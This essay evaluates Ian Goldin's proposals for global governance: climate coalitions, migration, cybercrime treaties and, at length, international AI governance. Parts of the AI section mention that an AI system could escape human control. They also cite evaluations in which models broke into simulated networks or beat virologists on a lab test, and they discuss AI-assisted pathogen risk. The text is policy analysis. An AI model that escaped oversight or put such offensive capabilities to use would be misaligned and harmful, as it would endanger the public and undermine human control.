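By that October, the C40 network of cities and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development strongly supported the plan. But the school was still approaching countries about joining, according to its progress report, *Taking action now, for the long term* (2014). There is no sign that the coalition ever started. Governments, whose laws Goldin considers indispensable, were harder to interest than cities and companies.

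The commission's other idea, CyberEx, made even less progress. The Conversation described it as an independent international platform, open to all, that would monitor internet threats and help combat them. A year later, CyberEx was not among the four recommendations the school said it was taking forward. It would probably have faced the same problem as early reporting of disease, because a company that reports a break-in helps others prepare but also reveals its own weakness.

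The Council on Foreign Relations' *Looking Past the Inbox* (2013) praised the commission's report as full of innovative ideas but found it politically unrealistic. The reviewer thought the commission treated a lack of knowledge as the main obstacle to agreement, when countries often understand each other but want different things. The fate of the climate coalition suggests he was right.

### What happened when China joined the migration body

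Goldin writes in the book excerpt that the International Organization for Migration (IOM) fails the test of selective inclusion and cannot resolve the questions it faces without China as a member. China joined in 2016, the year the IOM became part of the UN system.

Two years later, governments negotiated the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration, the first broad international agreement on migration. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 152 votes to 5 in December 2018, with China in favour. The United States, which has more immigrants than any other country, voted against it, along with Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic and Israel. The compact isn't binding, and it confirms each country's right to decide its own migration policy.

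This is a modest result for a change that Goldin considered essential. China's absence was a gap, but it wasn't holding migration policy back. Countries that attract migrants can already decide whom to admit, so they gain little by sharing that decision with the countries migrants leave. The United States has been in the IOM for decades and still rejected the compact.

### Does the world need new institutions?

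Goldin has given three different answers to whether the world needs new institutions. His 2010 paper with Vogel calls for some. His July 2013 article allows for them "when old ones cannot cope". But in the excerpt from the book, he writes that the world doesn't need more global institutions, and should reform the existing ones and close some.

Governments can reconcile these by closing an old body whenever they open a new one. The commission suggested doing this with sunset clauses, which would make publicly funded institutions regularly justify their existence. But Goldin knew of no existing body to reform for cyber security, one of his "orphans". The July version is the most sensible of the three, and the line in the excerpt is better read as a warning against setting up a new body in place of settling an argument.

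### Who pays, and what can they trade?

In his review, Lesage objects that gridlock on climate change comes from power, inequality and the way billions of people live, as well as from bad institutions. He asks whether rich countries are transferring enough money and technology to poorer ones. Goldin does recognize the role of power. He complains about big countries that ignore the rules, and he doubts that the American coal industry's influence reflects what voters want. But none of his five principles deals with who should pay.

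Negotiators often can't agree on funding, so it would not be enough for Goldin to reply that his principles are for organising talks and leave funding to them. Better rules on attendance would not have produced the money in Antalya, where countries could not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change, and many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance.

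John Bunzl, who reviewed the book for HuffPost UK, thinks the talks are too narrow, because governments that stand to lose on a single issue have nothing to gain in exchange. He wants governments to combine issues into package deals and carry out each whole package simultaneously, so that no country loses business by going first. His review promotes the Simultaneous Policy (Simpol), a campaign he founded, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

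Goldin prefers to keep negotiations simple, but the history of trade talks gives some support both to that approach and to trading across issues. The Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, succeeded by combining issues in a package. Rich countries got rules on patents and services, while poorer ones got better access for their textiles and farm goods. The Doha Round, which began in 2001, used the same method but stalled because every added issue gave some country another reason to refuse. Trading across issues seems most useful when a few countries are bargaining and each has something the others want. That makes it a good addition to Goldin's small groups, though it doesn't help Tuvalu, which has very little to trade.

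### The democratic deficit

Hearson is uneasy about organisations that escape the constraints of elections. Hearson also reads Goldin as wanting these organisations to connect directly with citizens, partly because national democracy, in Hearson's words, "just doesn't work very well".

When Pod Academy asked about a "democratic deficit" in global agreements, Goldin admitted there was some truth in it, but he called the phrase a slogan until people say what they mean by it. If every country has one vote, he argued, China counts for no more than the Maldives. (He put the Maldives' population at about 50,000. It was closer to 400,000, but still tiny compared with China's.) If votes follow population, wealth or pollution, the results are completely different. He added that rich people and lobbyists already distort national democracies, and that democracy is only worth having if we survive to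 use it.

Goldin's question about how to count votes is a good one, and Hearson doesn't answer it. His remark about staying alive is much weaker, since any government could use it to justify almost any emergency power. Goldin also doesn't address Hearson's main worry, which is how people can remove those who make bad decisions for them. Variable geometry makes this harder. Voters in Tuvalu can replace their own government, but if that government has no seat in the emissions talks, their votes can't affect the outcome.

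## What does the argument imply for governing AI and other new technologies?

Goldin worried in 2013 that technology was moving faster than regulators, and that it would let a few individuals cause a disaster. AI has made both worries more pressing. It is also a good test of his five principles, because he didn't design them with AI in mind.

### Cheap tools and slow regulators

The lag starts inside companies. Goldin told Pod Academy that very young people managed the new technologies in bank trading rooms, while the risk committees above them consisted of "generally old men" who didn't know how to ask the right questions. If a bank's own managers don't understand a product, its regulators are unlikely to. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly warns in an interview, GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio* (July 2026), that AI is evolving faster than the institutions around it.

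Goldin's other example was the falling cost of DNA synthesis and sequencing, which he said could allow small groups to create a pandemic on purpose. He somewhat blurs the difference between sequencing, which is reading DNA, and synthesis, which is making it. Synthesis is the dangerous part, because DNA data on a computer can't infect anyone. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $10,000 by 2013, but the price of synthesis fell much more slowly. Even so, by 2017 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a probably extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

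The Canadians were expert virologists, but AI may make that expertise easier to get. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about laboratory problems, experts got 22% right in their own specialities and the best AI model got about twice as many. Executive Functions' *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, an interview with a former US homeland security adviser, is about preparing for weapons designed with "a laptop and an AI account". But somebody still has to grow the virus, and a written test doesn't measure whether a beginner could do that.

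Companies that sell DNA are an obvious place to stop a biological attack. Many check orders for dangerous sequences, but most governments don't require it, so a customer turned away by one company can try another in a laxer country. Cybercriminals can likewise work from wherever the police are weakest or least interested. If only nine out of ten countries guard against threats like these, the world gets much less than nine-tenths of the protection it would have if all ten did.

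Goldin thought the same tools could help the defenders. He suggested that phones could act as biosensors and that global "SWAT teams" could isolate an outbreak at its source. Neither exists yet, but laboratories used cheap sequencing to spot new variants during COVID-19, sometimes in sewage. He also admired the small groups that used the internet to set off the Arab Spring protests. The protests brought down several governments within months, though most of those countries later fell into civil war or returned to authoritarian rule.

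### Did cyber security have no home?

When Goldin said there was no international organisation for cyber security, a treaty on cybercrime had existed for more than a decade. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the Budapest Convention in November 2001, and it took effect in July 2004, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Countries that join the convention must outlaw a list of crimes, such as breaking into computers, and help one another investigate them.

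The convention needed only five ratifications to take effect. About 40 countries had joined by the time Goldin's book came out, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 members in June 2026 and 13 more countries invited to join. Goldin overlooked one of the best examples of his idea, in which a willing group starts and others join when they are ready. Its weakness, as his critics would expect, is that Russia and China never joined. Russia objected in particular to a clause that lets foreign police obtain some data from its territory without asking its government.

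Russia pushed for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly agreed to negotiate one in December 2019 and adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It will take effect once 40 states have become parties, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. After 72 states signed it in October 2025, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected this to happen soon. According to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, more than 90 governments had signed by late September 2026, including those of China, Russia, India and Britain but not the United States. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it.

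The Treaty Database also records that each of the three has opted out of the clause that lets a dispute go to the International Court of Justice. In Goldin's football comparison, this is like joining a league without accepting that a referee can send players off.

Goldin was therefore wrong to suggest that nothing existed, but both treaties are about crime. Neither creates a body that can stop an attack in progress, and the UN has only voluntary norms for governments that hack each other. Meanwhile, attacks are becoming cheap. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The tests were run with safeguards off, no active defenders and some accidental extra access.

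### What Goldin has said about AI

Since the book, Goldin has talked about AI mainly in connection with jobs and poor countries. He wrote and presented a BBC series called *Will AI Kill Development?*, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ian Goldin*. tutor2u's *Will AI kill developing world growth?* (2019) reports that he argued in an article on the same subject that AI could bring affordable basic medical services to millions of people. But he feared that it would also draw software engineers to rich countries and that robots would take the factory jobs that developing countries need. In August 2025 he recorded a podcast on globalisation, AI and migration.

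Ian Goldin's website lists his articles and interviews up to July 2026, and none of the titles is about how to govern AI. There is no sign that he has applied the five principles to it, so the application below is not his. The Oxford Martin School, which he used to direct, has a programme on the subject, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its *International AI Governance* page lists rivalry and differences between states as extra difficulties at the international level.

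### The arrangements in December 2026

Governments have set up several overlapping forums for AI, and none of them can give an order to a country or a company.

The UN has two forums on AI. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The UN appointed them in February 2026, although the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026). The panel published its first assessment on 1 July. The second forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. It doesn't negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI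 Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

Britain started a separate series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of advanced AI. In Seoul the next year, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The most recent summit was in Delhi in February 2026. The change in name from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Impact Summit in Delhi broadly reflects how the agenda has shifted.

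China also launched an initiative with 28 other countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026).

Britain has since changed its approach. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

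The compact will need the United States, whose position is unclear. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

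### Which AI problems need global action?

Subsidiarity would remove most AI problems from the international agenda. A national government can deal with a company's hiring software that discriminates against women, and a school can decide for itself whether to ban chatbots from exams. Other countries can choose different rules without leaving anyone much worse off.

A few problems with AI meet Goldin's test of dramatic and irreversible consequences. A model could help people make pathogens that spread across borders, or attack computer networks anywhere, and an AI system could escape human control. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is also irreversible, because anyone can copy the file and no government can recall every copy.

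This list is much shorter than the one Camelli and de Mooij propose. They want the Global Dialogue to produce a roadmap with six outcomes, including guidelines on how public authorities buy and use AI. Such guidelines may well be useful, but a country can write its own, and every extra topic gives some government another reason to object.

### Who has to take part?

It looks easier to bring together the governments needed to govern AI than those needed to address climate change, because only a handful are indispensable. Goldin wanted the twenty largest emitters in the climate talks. For AI, American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite from the UN's telecommunications agency. The Netherlands and Taiwan also matter, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the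 most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips.

AI companies would also need to take part in the negotiations. Only an AI developer knows what its unreleased models can do, whereas governments can find out for themselves most of what oil companies know about the climate. *The AI power paradox*, a 2023 essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, treats such firms as powers in their own right. That is a reason to include them, but also a reason not to give them a vote. Goldin warns that polluters left to themselves would agree to make a problem worse, and his warning applies at least as well to companies racing each other as to countries.

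Deciding who should speak for the people affected is harder. Bangladesh can send a delegation to talk about floods, but an engineered virus could kill people anywhere, so no particular group of countries represents its potential victims. The economic losers are easier to identify, and Goldin's worries about engineers and factory jobs suggest that they include many developing countries. Camelli and de Mooij note that 118 countries take no part in the existing international initiatives on AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Finlay, the head of the Partnership on AI, contrasts the UN panel with the G7 meeting of June 2026, where heads of state met with technology executives while everyone else looked on. Goldin's principle would count against that meeting, which included neither China nor the countries most likely to lose.

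A small group could negotiate technical limits and then answer questions from the full membership at the Global Dialogue. The group would have to defend its decisions in public, although Tuvalu couldn't veto them.

### Can a small group go first?

Going first is much riskier on AI than on climate, at least for steps that would make a country lose its lead. A country that cuts its emissions alone still reduces warming slightly, but if one developer stops work on a dangerous model, a rival may build the same thing a few months later, so stopping would only have delayed it.

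Governments can take many useful small steps, such as sharing the results of safety tests, requiring DNA companies to screen their orders and warning each other about incidents. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no means of verification, but it needed the consent of only two leaders, and neither country had to give up anything it wanted.

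The EU has gone further by making some tests compulsory for powerful models. Its market is large enough that most companies would rather comply than leave. But a rule tied to sales has much less effect on models that companies keep for their own use or foreign armies build for themselves.

The Manchester Compact would start in the G20, which has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But the G20 decides by consensus, and its energy ministers couldn't agree even on phasing down fossil fuels. Agreement on a sentence about human control looks achievable, but agreement on the independent checks will be much harder, since someone would have to carry them out in American and Chinese laboratories.

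### Would the United States or China accept a red card?

The United States is unlikely to accept a ruling that stops one of its companies from training a model, since it voted against a scientific panel that can only write reports. China would probably be no more willing. Such a ruling would be harder to accept than a red card in football, which keeps a player out for a match or two, because a government that stops developing AI while its rival continues may believe it will never catch up.

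Chatham House, a London research institute, finds that this race is preventing the creation of forums for cooperation on shared risks. It puts expected AI investment in China in 2025 at $98 billion and reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The US figure excludes public money, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but both are large enough to make a voluntary halt expensive.

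Goldin's best hope for getting large countries to cooperate is that even they need others for something. He told Pod Academy that a country may have no use for an international institution on trade and then want one when it plans to invade Iraq. For AI, the obvious deal would exchange chips for caution. China wants advanced chips that the United States has restricted since 2022, and the United States would like Chinese companies to be more careful about the models they publish. Neither government has offered this deal, and many in Washington would see it as arming a rival.

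### How could anyone check?

The more a government could gain by cheating, the more reliable monitoring has to be. Suppose a government gains 10 if it breaks a promise undetected but loses 30 if other governments find out. Cheating benefits it on average unless the chance of detection is more than one in four. If it thinks a secret AI model would give it a lasting lead worth 90, that chance has to be more than three in four. Monitoring that is good enough for an ordinary treaty could therefore fail to deter cheating in a race for AI superiority.

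Inspectors could look for the hardware used to train the largest AI models. Training takes many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. Since few companies make the chips, governments could register them and track where they go. But a building full of chips looks the same from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors would have to see what the chips are doing, and companies would fear that the inspectors might steal the model. Carbon emissions are easier to check, because anyone who knows how much coal a country burns can work out roughly how much carbon dioxide it emits.

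Goldin's preferred tools, mutual review and publicity, depend on someone knowing what to publicise. Employees who speak up would help, and so would disclosing incidents, which Britain wants the compact to include. But companies have the same reason to keep quiet that would have hampered CyberEx. The American limits on chip exports are a much stronger sanction, but China regards them as an attempt to hold it back. Like the EU's carbon charge, they are the easiest measure to enforce but the one the targeted country considers least legitimate.

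### Existing bodies or a new one?

The case for using existing bodies is that AI is a general tool, and many of the fields in which it can do harm already have regulators. The WHO knows about pathogens, the Basel Committee about banks and the Budapest Convention's members about cybercrime. They have staff and members now, while a new treaty would take years, during which AI would keep advancing. When the General Assembly agreed to negotiate the cybercrime convention in December 2019, the best language models could hardly keep a story consistent for a page. By the time the convention had three ratifications, the best models could break into company networks.

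Supporters of a central body reply that the same model can help a thief rob a bank and a terrorist make a virus, but each regulator sees only the uses in its own field. Bank supervisors made a similar mistake before 2008, when they examined banks individually and missed the links between them. Bremmer and Suleyman write that "AI cannot be governed like any previous technology" and want a new framework. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, proposes a treaty to deal with global risks, share the benefits and make decisions that countries accept as legitimate. In a framework convention, governments first agree on aims and procedures and add detailed commitments later, as they did on climate.

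Camelli and de Mooij also favour a single framework with annexes, and claim that health, migration and climate policy advanced only this way. The pandemic agreement does not fit this claim well, because its annex is still holding it up.

Existing regulators can handle most uses of AI, and a central body would only slow them down. But none of them is responsible for testing the most powerful models before anyone uses them. That job needs a new arrangement, though it could be a small one. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It worked as well as it did partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and partly because enriched uranium is hard to make and can't be copied like software. AI lacks the second advantage, but the United States and China may have a shared interest in preventing engineered pathogens,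 since neither gains if a terrorist can make one. That seems the best place to begin.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that rapid progress will be politically possible before a crisis, and want governments to prepare for one. Goldin's account includes a precedent, since the UN and the Bretton Woods institutions came out of the Second World War. More recently, the 2008 crash led to new banking rules within about two years, but the pandemic agreement is still incomplete six years after COVID-19 began. Much would depend on the kind of crisis. A narrow escape from an engineered virus would frighten Washington and Beijing about equally, while a crisis that revealed how far ahead one of them was would probably make the other race harder.
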